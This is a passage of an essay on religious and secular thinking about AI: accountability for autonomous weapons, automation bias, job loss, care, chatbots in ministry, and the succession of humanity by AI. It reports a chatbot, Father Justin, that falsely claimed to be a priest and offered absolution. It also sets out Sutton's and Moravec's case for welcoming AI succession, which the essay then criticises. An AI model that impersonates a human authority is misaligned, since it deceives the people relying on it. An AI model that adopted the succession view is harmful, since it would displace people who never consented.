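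Someone refused a loan has far less at stake than the victim of an air strike, but she has a similar complaint. She wants to know why, and to speak to someone who can change the decision. A bank could satisfy her without having an employee decide every application, as long as an employee could explain and reverse a refusal. Nobody can reverse a killing, so the person responsible for it has to be involved before it happens.

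In paragraphs 197 to 200, on weapons, Leo requires that decisions be traceable to the people who made them, that human beings control lethal force, and that states agree on international rules. Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026) quotes him as writing that it is "not permissible" to entrust lethal decisions to technology. JURIST's *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons* quotes his warning about "increasingly autonomous weapons systems practically beyond human reach to govern effectively".

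Leo also calls the "just war" theory outdated, according to Gulf Today. The theory is a long Christian and secular tradition about when a country may fight and how its soldiers must behave. In paragraph 99 of their 2025 note, the Vatican departments had argued that autonomous weapons weaken one of its principles, that war must be a last resort, by making war easier to start. Leo can still object to such weapons without the theory, because the claim that somebody must answer for a killing doesn't depend on any war being just. But he can't easily borrow arguments that start from the rules of a just war, including some of the best secular ones.

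### Who is accountable in Islamic and Jewish law

Muslim jurists use the word *mukallaf* for a person bound by God's commands, normally a sane adult. In a well-known saying of the Prophet Muhammad, the pen that records people's deeds is lifted from three people: the sleeper until he wakes, the child until he grows up, and the insane person until he recovers his reason. A machine isn't a *mukallaf* either, so it can't sin even when it does harm.

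Islamic law also has rules for harm done by things that can't sin. Another saying of the Prophet exempts injuries caused by animals from compensation, but jurists commonly held a rider liable for what his horse trampled, and many held an owner liable if his cattle got into a neighbour's crops at night. They accepted that sometimes nobody would have to pay, but made exceptions when someone was in control of the animal or should have been. A jurist who treated a drone like a horse would ask who was controlling it.

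Under the Majalla, the Ottoman civil code of the 1870s, if one person does harm directly and another only brings the situation about, the person who does the harm directly is liable. A machine can't be liable, so when a machine does the harm directly, a judge would have to look for a person further back in the chain of events.

The Talmud has a rule that there is no agent for a transgression (Kiddushin 42b). If Reuben sends Simeon to steal, Simeon is the thief, because he should have obeyed God rather than Reuben. This reasoning assumes an agent who has received God's commands and could have obeyed them, so it does not excuse a person who sends a machine.

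Bava Metzia 10b discusses a courtyard that "takes" stolen property for its owner when the property ends up inside. Ravina says the no-agent rule, which clears the sender of liability, applies only when the agent is himself bound by the commandment, while Rav Sama says it applies only when the agent can choose whether to act. A courtyard is neither bound by commandments nor able to choose, so its owner is liable, and the same reasoning would make someone liable for what an ordinary program does on his behalf. If a machine could really choose but had no commandments to keep, Ravina would still hold the sender liable, but under Rav Sama's test neither the sender nor the machine would be liable.

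The Mishnah, the legal collection the Talmud comments on, has a case closer to AI, in which someone sends a fire with a child and it does damage (Bava Kamma 6:4). Human courts can't make the sender pay, but he is liable "by the laws of Heaven". One opinion in the Talmud limits this exemption to a sender who gave the child a glowing coal, which the child then fanned. On that view, if he gave the child a flame, the court can make him pay because the damage was certain. An AI system that keeps learning after its release is more like the coal.

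In a 2019 responsum on AI for the law committee of Conservative Judaism, Rabbi Daniel Nevins asked whether Jews are liable for what machines do on their behalf, and whether autonomous systems should make life-and-death decisions.

### The responsibility gap

Secular philosophers have raised a similar problem on different grounds. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts from the principle that it is fair to hold someone responsible only if she had enough control, which requires that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives.

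The maker of an ordinary product passes control to the user along with the instructions. If a man burns his house down with a candle he was using normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects candles to explode. Matthias argued that learning machines disrupt this arrangement because they change their own rules while in use. He imagined a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The operator didn't command this, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it.

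Matthias also pointed out that a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so an injured person can't always treat one as a defect that somebody should have removed. He used the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody has enough control over a machine to take responsibility for what it does. He thought society would have to accept this gap or give up such machines, and he considered giving them up unrealistic.

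A responsibility gap can be acceptable. When a rover falls into a hole on Mars through nobody's fault, Matthias says, society shares the cost through taxes or insurance. Most people would accept this for the lift as well, but it would be much harder to accept for a massacre. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally be a war crime. He argued against blaming the programmers, who built it to act independently, the commanding officer, who couldn't predict what it would do, or the machine itself, which can't be meaningfully punished. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths.

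Schulzke replied in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already solves the problem by distributing responsibility among people at different levels. Armies hold commanders responsible for some crimes they didn't order, if they should have prevented them. This principle works well for an officer who sent out a weapon she knew was badly tested. It works less well if everyone tested the weapon properly and it still shot a family, because punishing her would only give the public someone to blame.

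*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both Sparrow's argument and the argument that autonomous weapons are wrong because they can't act for the right reasons. It concludes that such weapons are not morally problematic in principle. The argument about reasons is closer to Francis's than Sparrow's is. It would still apply even if a court could always find someone to convict.

Religious writers can also hold someone guilty in cases where Matthias would say nobody is to blame, because blaming anyone would be unfair. The rabbis who discussed the child with the fire thought a person could be guilty before God even if no court could hold him liable. That may trouble the conscience of a weapons designer who believes it, but the victims still need a law to get an explanation and compensation.

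### Thirty seconds a target

A hypothetical case shows how an army could formally satisfy Leo's requirements. A system proposes 120 targets in an hour to one officer, who has 30 seconds to approve or reject each one. She sees a name, a photograph, a location and a confidence score, then presses a green or red button.

For every strike the officer approves, her army records her name and the time to the second, so investigators can trace the approval to a person. But the reasons for putting a man on the target list are in the system, and she couldn't tell his widow what they were. Investigators can find someone to blame in the record, but no one who knew why he was killed.

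The officer also controls lethal force, in that nothing happens until she presses green, but all her information comes from the system she is meant to check. To give each target ten minutes, the army would have to use 20 officers or cut the list to six targets an hour. Either change would remove most of the speed the army bought the system to gain. Matthias made the same point about a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no specialist. He wrote that nobody would need the machine if there were an expert to check every result.

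An international rule requiring "human approval" would not help, because the officer already gives it. The rule would have to cover how long she has to decide, what she can see besides the system's summary, and whether anyone punishes her for rejecting too many. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in the officer's position a "moral crumple zone" because she is there to take the blame when something goes wrong, much as the front of a car is there to absorb the impact of a crash.

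The numbers are invented but plausible. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system called Lavender had marked. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to examine every target independently.

### How well people catch a machine's errors

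Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested something like the officer's position in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Volunteers in a simulated drone mission saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its mark, and had to say whether it was an enemy or a civilian and whether to fire. After a robot agreed or disagreed, they could change their minds.

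The robot's advice was random, but when it disagreed with the volunteers, they changed their answers in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing. They weren't trained soldiers, and the images were meant to be hard to remember, so a real officer might do better. But the researchers had first shown them pictures of dead and injured civilians to make them take the task seriously.

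Experts make similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in about 20% of cases and the most experienced in about 46%.

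If a tenth of the officer's 120 targets were wrong, she would have 12 errors to find each hour. Even if she did as well as the most experienced radiologists, she would miss six or seven. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a human at the end of the process is a poor safeguard unless someone designs the rest of the process around her. This is a problem for the religious argument because people often control machines badly, and Leo and Francis ask for human control partly to protect people.

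### If the machine makes fewer mistakes

If machines become better than people at some life-and-death task, insisting on a human decision would lead to more deaths, and the people who died would be no better off because someone with a conscience had made the mistake.

There is already some evidence for this. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use the chatbot GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. The chatbot working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, which means that much of its advantage disappeared when a doctor was in charge. Written cases are easier to diagnose than real patients, who forget details and leave things out, but AI models have also improved a great deal since 2024.

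The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the same argument about weapons. A robot doesn't panic or want revenge for a dead friend, and it can hold its fire until it is shot at, so it might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

Francis gave the beginning of a reply in his address when he said that an ethical decision takes account of values and duties as well as outcomes. Christians have traditionally held that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results, and Paul rejects the idea of doing evil so that good may come (Romans 3:8). If it is wrong in itself for a machine to choose to kill someone, a low error rate doesn't make it right. Even a weapon that never hit a civilian would kill soldiers without any person having judged that each of them had to die at that moment.

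That reply needs a reason for thinking such killing wrong in itself. The most plausible one is that a person has a claim not to be killed unless another person, who might have looked at him and held back, takes responsibility for it. Soldiers have sometimes spared an enemy they could lawfully have shot. But soldiers can also act out of hatred, and in many wars civilians have seen more hatred than mercy. Francis also didn't ask for a ban on artillery, though its crews rarely see the people they kill.

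Under the rule that no machine should choose to kill, an army could still let software block a strike when it detected children, as long as a person made every decision to fire. This would save some of the lives that Arkin has in mind. Francis's wording also allows an automatic gun to shoot down an incoming missile when no person has time to react, because the target is not a human being.

They can also question the comparison of error rates. A system that does well in tests may meet conditions in war that nobody tested, and thousands of copies would then make the same mistake on the same day. If autonomous weapons make wars easier to start, as the Vatican departments fear, fewer deaths per battle could still mean more deaths overall. These predictions could be wrong, so someone who believes a machine must never choose to kill has to accept that the rule might, in some war, lead to more innocent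 deaths than it prevents.

### Medicine and driving

A strict ban on delegating decisions to machines would be much harder to accept in medicine. The Vatican departments welcome AI that helps with diagnosis, but say in paragraph 74 that treatment decisions must always remain with a human person and "should never be delegated to AI". Read literally, this would rule out insulin pumps that adjust their own dose and implanted defibrillators, which detect a dangerous heart rhythm and give a shock without anyone's approval. The departments surely didn't mean to condemn either device.

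The argument about killing doesn't apply to medicine, because a doctor is trying to save the patient, and a device that heals her more reliably does her no wrong. The patient can also consent, which a man on a target list can't. If she asks for an automatic pump after a doctor has explained its risks, she has made a human decision about her own treatment.

Paragraph 74 makes more sense for choices that depend on what matters to a patient. Whether an 88-year-old should have another round of chemotherapy depends on how she wants to spend the time she has left. A program may predict her chances better than her doctor can, but she and her doctor should still decide. Paragraph 74 makes least sense for Matthias's rural clinic, where a patient without the machine's diagnosis may get none at all. In paragraph 72, the departments themselves hope that AI will bring care to isolated people.

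Driving is further still from Francis's examples. A car that brakes for a cyclist isn't judging what she deserves, and no human driver exercises much practical wisdom in half a second. Researchers at Waymo, who have an interest in the result, reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. If independent researchers keep finding similar results, it would be hard to justify putting a person back at the wheel just so that someone can be held responsible.

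In that case, responsibility moves to the people who design the cars, decide that they are safe enough, and license them. That fits the departments' request for accountability at each stage. If a driverless car kills a child, her parents should be able to find out which company must explain what happened and which official let the car on the road.

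## Replacement in work, care and ministry

A driverless taxi may be safer than a human driver, and its maker may take responsibility for every accident, but it still puts the driver out of work. Most of the Christian leaders who have written about AI would say that he was worse off even if the government paid him his former earnings until he retired. Someone who thinks of a job as a way of getting money would disagree, because the driver would have the same income and forty more free hours a week.

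### Why replacing the wage is not enough

In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII was worried about employers who wore people out, not about machines that replaced them. In paragraph 20 he calls it shameful to value workers only for their physical strength, and says employers owe them a just wage and time for their religious duties. Paragraph 17 is more relevant to AI. Leo says there that even if Adam had never sinned, people would have worked, by choice and with delight, and that the Fall made work compulsory and painful. If he is right, God intended work to be part of human life, and people are not better off without it.

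In *Laborem Exercens*, John Paul II (1981) bases a theory of work on the same chapters of Genesis. He distinguishes work in the objective sense, which is what people produce and the tools they use, from work in the subjective sense, which is the person doing it. He thinks the subjective sense matters more, since Jesus spent most of his life as a carpenter, doing the kind of labour that the ancient world left to slaves. He concludes in section 6 that work is "for man" rather than man "for work".

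John Paul II says in section 9 of *Laborem Exercens* that a person becomes "more a human being" by working. A bricklayer who builds walls for years becomes patient and skilled, and her neighbours come to trust her work. If a robot builds the walls instead, compensation can replace her lost earnings, but it cannot give her the patience, skill and trust she would have gained from the work.

In section 5 of Laborem Exercens, John Paul II calls technology an ally but says it can become almost an enemy. It can put people out of work, take away their satisfaction and responsibility, or make them its slaves. A machine may therefore have supplanted, in John Paul's sense, a warehouse worker who walks wherever a headset sends her, even though she has kept her job and her pay.

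In paragraphs 148 to 156 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV applies this teaching to AI. He treats access to work as a test of any economy, because work forms the person. A country that grew richer while millions had no work would fail that test, even if it paid them generously. In the June 2026 Lords debate, the Bishop of Oxford quoted Leo as saying that work "expresses and enhances the dignity of our lives", according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford takes part in debate on role of AI in society* (2026). John Paul had used nearly the same words 45 years earlier.

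Catholic Stand's *Magnifica Humanitas*, a commentary on the encyclical, argues that Leo retreats into familiar teaching on the subject of work. The complaint has some force, because the earlier popes assumed that employers needed workers. John Paul put much of his hope in workers acting together, but a 23-year-old whom nobody will hire cannot put pressure on employers by going on strike.

Experimental evidence suggests that income alone isn't enough. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues randomly assigned 745 people in Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh to receive paid work, the same amount of money without work, or neither. The work improved people's mental wellbeing much more than the money did, and 66% of those given work were willing to continue for a while unpaid. But refugees in a camp have very little else to do, so the taxi driver might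 miss his job less than they would.

Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in *Changing Identity* (2014) that long-term unemployed people in Germany became happier when they reached retirement, although their days had hardly changed. Some of the harm of unemployment therefore seems to come from failing to do what other people expect. If nobody expected a man of fifty to have a job, that part of the harm would disappear.

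John Paul could accept this, because he defines work as any human activity, manual or intellectual, that people can recognise as work. By that definition, the taxi driver is working if he looks after his grandchildren or restores old boats. But then the argument supports a right to useful activity, which is weaker than a right to a job. Religious leaders often move from one to the other without saying so.

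Religious leaders have a reason to prefer jobs to government payments. Maimonides, the twelfth-century Jewish philosopher, ranked eight degrees of charity. The highest was giving a poor person a gift, loan, partnership or job that meant they no longer had to beg. He cared about dependence as well as poverty. A taxi driver who stops working and lives on a government payment loses the bargaining power that came with the job, and has to hope that the next government keeps the payment.

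The popes therefore ask for compensation, but also for more than that. Leo XIII wanted just wages and weekly rest, and John Paul II added that society has a duty to support people who can't find work. The Bishop of Oxford asked the British government to invest more in entry-level jobs, keep human contact in recruitment, and create new public institutions, as Britain did when it founded the BBC in response to radio. His requests are more practical than most, but he didn't say who would pay for jobs that employers no longer wanted to fill.

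### What has happened to jobs

The bishop also told the Lords that warehouses, call centres, coding and entry-level professional jobs were seeing "vast reductions in the workforce". Lord Markham, a Conservative, replied that manufacturing jobs had declined dramatically in the twentieth century and society had adapted. He said there were no software engineers or personal trainers a hundred years ago. The evidence so far doesn't fully support either position.

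Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month and found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in their sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. Even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it grew by about 4%.

The exception was workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 workers it started with, the exposed group now has 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 it would have if it had kept pace. Nearly half of that gap is growth that never happened, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

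Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford say they describe a pattern and have not shown that AI caused it. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites newer papers that point to remote work, which makes junior staff more expensive to train and began spreading slightly before generative AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they allow for remote work. But it shrinks when they allow for education, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

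Other researchers have found less job loss from AI, or even job gains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. But it also cites a study in which writers' monthly earnings on one freelance site fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) leans towards the view that AI displaces workers, but mentions that Johnston and Makridis found employment and wage gains for younger workers.

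If young people are losing out, most are probably struggling to get hired rather than losing jobs they already had. Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the gap mainly to reduced hiring. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) likewise finds fewer young workers in exposed occupations without higher unemployment among them, which suggests that fewer are entering those occupations.

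This matters for the religious argument because redundancy pay can't help someone who was never hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may substitute for the kind of knowledge that people can write down and schools teach, and complement the kind that comes with experience. Graduates turn the first kind into the second in their first job. If John Paul is right about what work does for people, a graduate who can't find that job misses out on those benefits as well as the salary.

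Mullally told the Lords that record numbers of 18-to-24-year-olds were already outside work, education and training, and that AI agents would make this worse. The minister replied that AI may be changing hiring in some occupations, but that no single factor explains the trends. That reply is closer to the evidence about the present, though Mullally may be right about the future.

### Drudgery and the Sabbath

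Much paid work does little to build anyone's character. A pope who praises hard work may never have cleaned offices at four in the morning, and many cleaners would gladly let a machine do the job if they still got paid.

John Paul II uses Thomas Aquinas's idea of an arduous good, something worth having although it is hard. He says that work is good in spite of its toil, and "perhaps, in a sense, because of it". That is believable for a surgeon or a stonemason, but much less so for someone who watches violent videos all day to decide which ones a website should delete. John Paul admits that people can use work to degrade others, citing forced labour in concentration camps. The benefit presumably depends on whether the job leaves the worker anything to decide.

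Leo XIII leaves more room for labour-saving machines. If the pain of work comes from the Fall and not from work itself, it is not impious to use machines to reduce that pain. Mullally also welcomes AI that takes over repetitive and administrative tasks. But Leo XIII warned, in paragraph 18, that anyone who promises people a life of undisturbed rest and enjoyment is deluding them. He meant the socialists of his day, but the warning also fits some technology companies.

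It is harder to say which jobs machines should take. John Paul II refuses to rank workers by the kind of work they do, and a hospital cleaner may be proud of her ward. An employer who follows him can't assume that a dull-looking job is worthless to the person doing it, and would have to ask workers which parts of their jobs they want to keep.

The Sabbath seems to support a stronger objection. God commands a day of rest in Exodus 20, and Rabbi Abraham Joshua Heschel argued in *The Sabbath* (1951) that the weekdays exist for the sake of the Sabbath. If rest is the purpose of work, machines that let people rest every day would be a blessing.

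Jewish law suggests that someone who makes nothing during the week has nothing to stop on the Sabbath. The rabbis listed 39 kinds of forbidden work, and the test is whether a person is making something, however little effort it takes. A man may in principle drag a heavy table across his dining room on the Sabbath, but he may not write two letters of the alphabet. He stops making things for a day and accepts that the world goes on without him.

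The Sabbath counts against the view that people get their worth from working. John Paul comes close to this view when he says that work increases human dignity. But if an unconscious patient has full dignity, working can't give an accountant more. He could mean that people live up to their dignity by working, as a citizen lives up to her citizenship by voting. In that case an unemployed man is no less worthy than anyone else, but he has fewer chances to use his abilities. Lord Clement-Jones, who described himself in the Lords debate as a liberal humanist, accepted the claim in Leo's encyclical that nobody can be reduced to productivity.

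### At the bedside

The argument about work concerns what the worker loses. A second argument concerns the person the worker serves, such as a patient, and it would hold even if the nurse being replaced were happy to retire.

Mullally was a nurse, and later the government's chief nursing officer for England, before she became a full-time priest. She says human touch and eye contact are invaluable at moments such as telling a patient very difficult news or supporting a woman through the delivery of her baby. She limits the claim to "some of these settings", and in the same speech praises automated ultrasound and software that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

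She doesn't explain where the line falls, but it could sensibly depend on whether it matters who does the work. An accurate ultrasound image is equally useful whatever produced it, while the value of comfort lies partly in who gives it. If a robot said to a dying man exactly what a good nurse would have said, in the same tone, he would still lack the company of someone who could have been elsewhere, who will also die one day, and who may think of him afterwards.

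People seem to value comfort more when they believe it comes from a person. In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. They showed participants replies written by AI, but told some of them that a person had written the replies. Those participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive than the others did.

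But no person had written those replies, so the participants benefited from a false belief. If comfort were only a feeling, a hospital could provide it by lying. A religious leader who rejects that conclusion has to say that it matters whether a person really wrote the words, as well as whether the reader believes it. A widow who drew strength for a year from her sister's letters, and then discovered that her sister had set up a program to write them, would probably feel both that she had lost something and that she had never had it.

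Leo XIV discusses simulated relationships in paragraph 100 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, just after saying that AI systems imitate empathy but feel nothing. If he is right, someone who confides in a chatbot every night may really feel less lonely, but nobody has got to know her. Mullally quotes Leo telling young Catholics in November 2025 to use AI in such a way that, if it disappeared tomorrow, they would still know how to form friendships. That test would rule out an AI companion that left a teenager unable to talk to her classmates, whether or not the companion had feelings for her.

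The argument shows only that a person can give something a machine can't, not that a human visit is always better. A nurse with eleven other patients may be short-tempered, and a frightened patient might reasonably prefer a chatbot that responds calmly at any hour.

### When nobody else is coming

Many people who turned to a chatbot would do so when no nurse was available. An 84-year-old widower whose children live abroad, and whose council pays for two short visits a day, might otherwise be watching television.

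Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), found that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos. The effects over longer periods are less clear. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks, and those who used it most were lonelier and spent less time with other people. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the loneliness may have come first. The House of Lords Library mentioned both possible benefits of AI companions and the risk that they would give people less reason to keep up their friendships.

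The religious argument is about what other people owe a widower who uses a chatbot, so its criticism applies to his children, his neighbours and the council. It gives no good reason to take the chatbot away from him. *Antiqua et nova*, a Vatican document, warns in paragraph 73 that replacing the relationship between patients and those who care for them could deepen the loneliness of illness. A council could easily replace that relationship without meaning to, by installing a chatbot, finding that he complained less, and cutting one of the visits he receives.

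A story in the Talmud (Nedarim 40a) suggests what a sick person would lose if a machine replaced human visitors. One of Rabbi Akiva's students fell ill, and none of the scholars visited him. Akiva went and had the floor swept and sprinkled with water, and the student recovered. A machine could have swept the floor, but nobody had noticed that the student needed it swept until Akiva visited.

### Confession, sermons and rulings

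The arguments about work and care both apply to clergy, who do a job and comfort people. But many clergy also hold an office that a machine may be unable to hold.

Catholic law allows only a priest to hear a sacramental confession. When an American company released a confession app in 2011, the Vatican's spokesman, Federico Lombardi, said it could not replace a dialogue with a priest. In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends the faith, launched a chatbot called Father Justin. It told users it was a real priest and offered one of them absolution. Within days, Catholic Answers began presenting the character as a layman instead.

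Catholics hold that only an ordained priest can absolve sins, however empathetic he is. Since Augustine's dispute with the Donatists, who thought that unworthy clergy could not give valid sacraments, Catholics have held that a sacrament doesn't depend on the priest's virtue. Even a bored priest can therefore absolve a sinner. A chatbot can't, however kind its replies are, because no bishop has ordained it, and no improvement in AI could change that. The rule gives no reason to object to a chatbot that doesn't claim to absolve anyone. In 2024 a Catholic chapel in Lucerne put an AI Jesus in its confessional, told visitors that they weren't making a confession, and recorded about 900 conversations.

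Some churches let people preach without being ordained, so the objection to AI sermons has to rest on something other than ordination. In February 2026, Pope Leo XIV asked the priests of Rome not to prepare homilies with AI. He said that giving a true homily means sharing faith, and that AI will never be able to do this.

But preachers have long used other people's words. Augustine, whose order Leo belongs to, allowed those who spoke well but composed badly to memorize sermons written by others. In the sixteenth century, the Church of England printed official homilies for clergy to read aloud. Leo could answer that those sermons had authors who believed them. A priest who reads out a model's text and means it may still be sharing his own faith, though he has skipped the study and prayer that might have deepened it.

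In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues studied visitors to the Kyoto temple where the robot Mindar preaches, and ran a randomised experiment at a Taoist temple. At both temples, people found robot preachers less credible than human ones and were less committed to the religion after hearing them. The researchers' explanation is that listeners look for signs that a preacher believes what he says and lives by it, though novelty may also explain part of the effect.

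In March 2024, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints published principles for its own use of AI, under which AI should "support and not supplant" the connection between God and his children. The Church also promises to tell people when they are dealing with AI, to protect sacred and personal information, and to check what its systems produce. Translating a talk into Tongan clearly supports that connection. The principles are less helpful for judging a chatbot that answers a grieving member's questions about heaven, because it could support the member's connection with God or supplant it.

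Jewish and Muslim scholars worry more about rulings. In the Talmud (Sotah 22a), the rabbis say that men who have memorised a great deal of legal tradition and can recite it on request ruin the world when they decide cases from it. Commentators explain that such men don't know the reasons behind the law. Many rabbis fear the same from a chatbot. A better chatbot might meet this objection by giving the reasons and applying them correctly, but it would still lack the apprenticeship to a recognised teacher and the community's acceptance that give a rabbi his authority.

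Muslim institutions have been willing to automate simple answers. In 2019, Dubai's Islamic affairs department launched a "Virtual Ifta" service that initially covered about 200 questions on prayer. Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, the state office for fatwas, devoted its August 2025 conference to training muftis in the age of AI. The country's Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, says AI can help a mufti but not replace him. Jurists hold that a fatwa must fit the circumstances of the person asking. The answer to how to make up a missed prayer is fairly standard, but when a woman asks whether her husband's angry words have divorced her, someone has to find out what he said, what he meant and whether she is safe.

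### What believers ask chatbots

Opinion surveys are easier to find than good figures on how many believers take such questions to AI. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults, and 73% said that AI should play no role in advising people about their faith. In the Barna survey from the same year, nearly half of practising Christians trusted AI to help them grow spiritually. These results seem to conflict, but the two firms asked different questions of different groups, and some people may use AI for advice about their faith even though they think it shouldn't have that role.

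Chao (2026), in *When AI Is Your Pastor*, says that AI should not replace pastors, but starts from the fact that people already ask it for guidance. Chao tested 14 models on 120 scenarios, each built around a question someone might ask about Christian belief or life. These questions need different kinds of answer. In Chao's example, a person feels unsafe, and their spouse says that their church's teaching on submission means staying. A good answer would focus more on safety than on theology.

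Each model answered with and without extra instructions, which covered, among other things, when to refer someone to a pastor, doctor, lawyer or emergency service. The instructions raised overall scores by about 4 points on average, and scores for referring people to human help by 10.8. The exact numbers deserve some caution because other AI models did the scoring and Chao works for Fide AI, a company with an interest in the subject. Asking a model to compare Christian perspectives helped with disputes such as infant baptism, but could make its answers worse when the person was in danger.

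## Replacement of humanity by its successors

Some religious leaders also warn about a kind of replacement that would leave no human beings at all, or none with any say in what happens to the world. This differs from a cashier losing her job to a self-service till or a congregation preferring a chatbot to its pastor, because the cashier and the pastor are still alive afterwards.

Humanity could be replaced in two ways. People might choose it because they think machines or radically altered humans would make better inhabitants of the earth, or machines might displace people who never agreed to it and couldn't prevent it. These possibilities call for different arguments, because someone who wants a handover needs to hear why it would be wrong, while someone who fears a hostile machine already thinks so and wants to know how likely it is and who will stop it.

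In paragraphs 112 to 128 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV writes mainly about replacement that people choose. The theologians who advise the Vatican also write mainly about this, while American evangelical leaders have written mostly about replacement that no one intends. *Antiqua et nova* mentions both in different paragraphs but doesn't connect them.

### Transhumanism and posthumanism

Leo criticises transhumanism and posthumanism. Transhumanists think people should use technology to surpass present human limits, including ageing and perhaps death. Posthumanists deny that humans have a central place in the world, and may not mind whether humanity survives. Some of them expect a new stage beyond humanity.

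The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), published two months before the encyclical, argues that transhumanism expects too much of humanity and posthumanism values it too little. In paragraph 14 it describes transhumanism as centred on human beings and their capabilities, and calls its hope of immortality through technology "both naive and arrogant". In paragraph 15 it says that posthumanists question whether there is any human form worth preserving, and calls this a kind of escapism that begins by devaluing the human.

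*Antiqua et nova* says in a footnote that transhumanism and posthumanism both see the body as an obstacle. In the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas*, the bioethicist Joseph Meaney calls transhumanism a form of neo-Gnosticism, after ancient sects that prized the spirit and despised the flesh. The charge of devaluing the body is fair to people who want to upload their minds to computers, but unfair to N. Katherine Hayles, who wrote *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), a standard work of academic posthumanism, partly to oppose "fantasies of unlimited power and disembodied immortality". Many academic posthumanists are more interested in how people treat animals than in replacing humanity.

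Cardinal Fernández, who heads the Vatican's doctrinal department, was more careful when he presented paragraphs 118 to 130 at the encyclical's launch. He said only that "some forms" of posthumanism go so far as to suggest replacing humanity (Fernández, 2026, *Address by His Eminence Card. Victor Manuel Fernández*).

### People who want a successor

Some eminent engineers support the replacement of humanity by machines. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Robot* (1999) that intelligent machines could displace people from existence rather quickly. This didn't alarm him much, because he thought of the machines as humanity's children, "built in our image and likeness". He thought people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

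Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on how machines learn from rewards. In 2023 he announced a talk called *AI Succession* by writing that people should "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". He gave his reasons in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation can decide for the whole of humanity.
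2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that either AI or people augmented by AI will succeed present humanity. He adds that people can choose to regard the machines as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

The third step is less certain than it looks. Biologists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody is known to have cloned a person since, even though no single government speaks for humanity on cloning either. Even if all four steps are right, they show that succession is coming, not that anyone should welcome it, just as an accurate forecast of an epidemic is no reason to welcome the disease. Sutton's case for welcoming succession therefore depends on the comparison with offspring, which the old distinction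 between begetting and making challenges.

Another objection is that the people who built a successor would be choosing for everyone else. A couple who decide to have a child don't decide that the neighbours' children will inherit nothing. If a few hundred engineers deliberately built a successor, the replacement would be their choice, but it would be unwilled for eight billion other people. A person can consent to having her own body altered, but she can't consent for everyone else to be displaced. This objection needs no theology, and Sutton's first step strengthens it, because if nobody can decide for humanity, nobody can consent for it either.

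### A borrowed heaven

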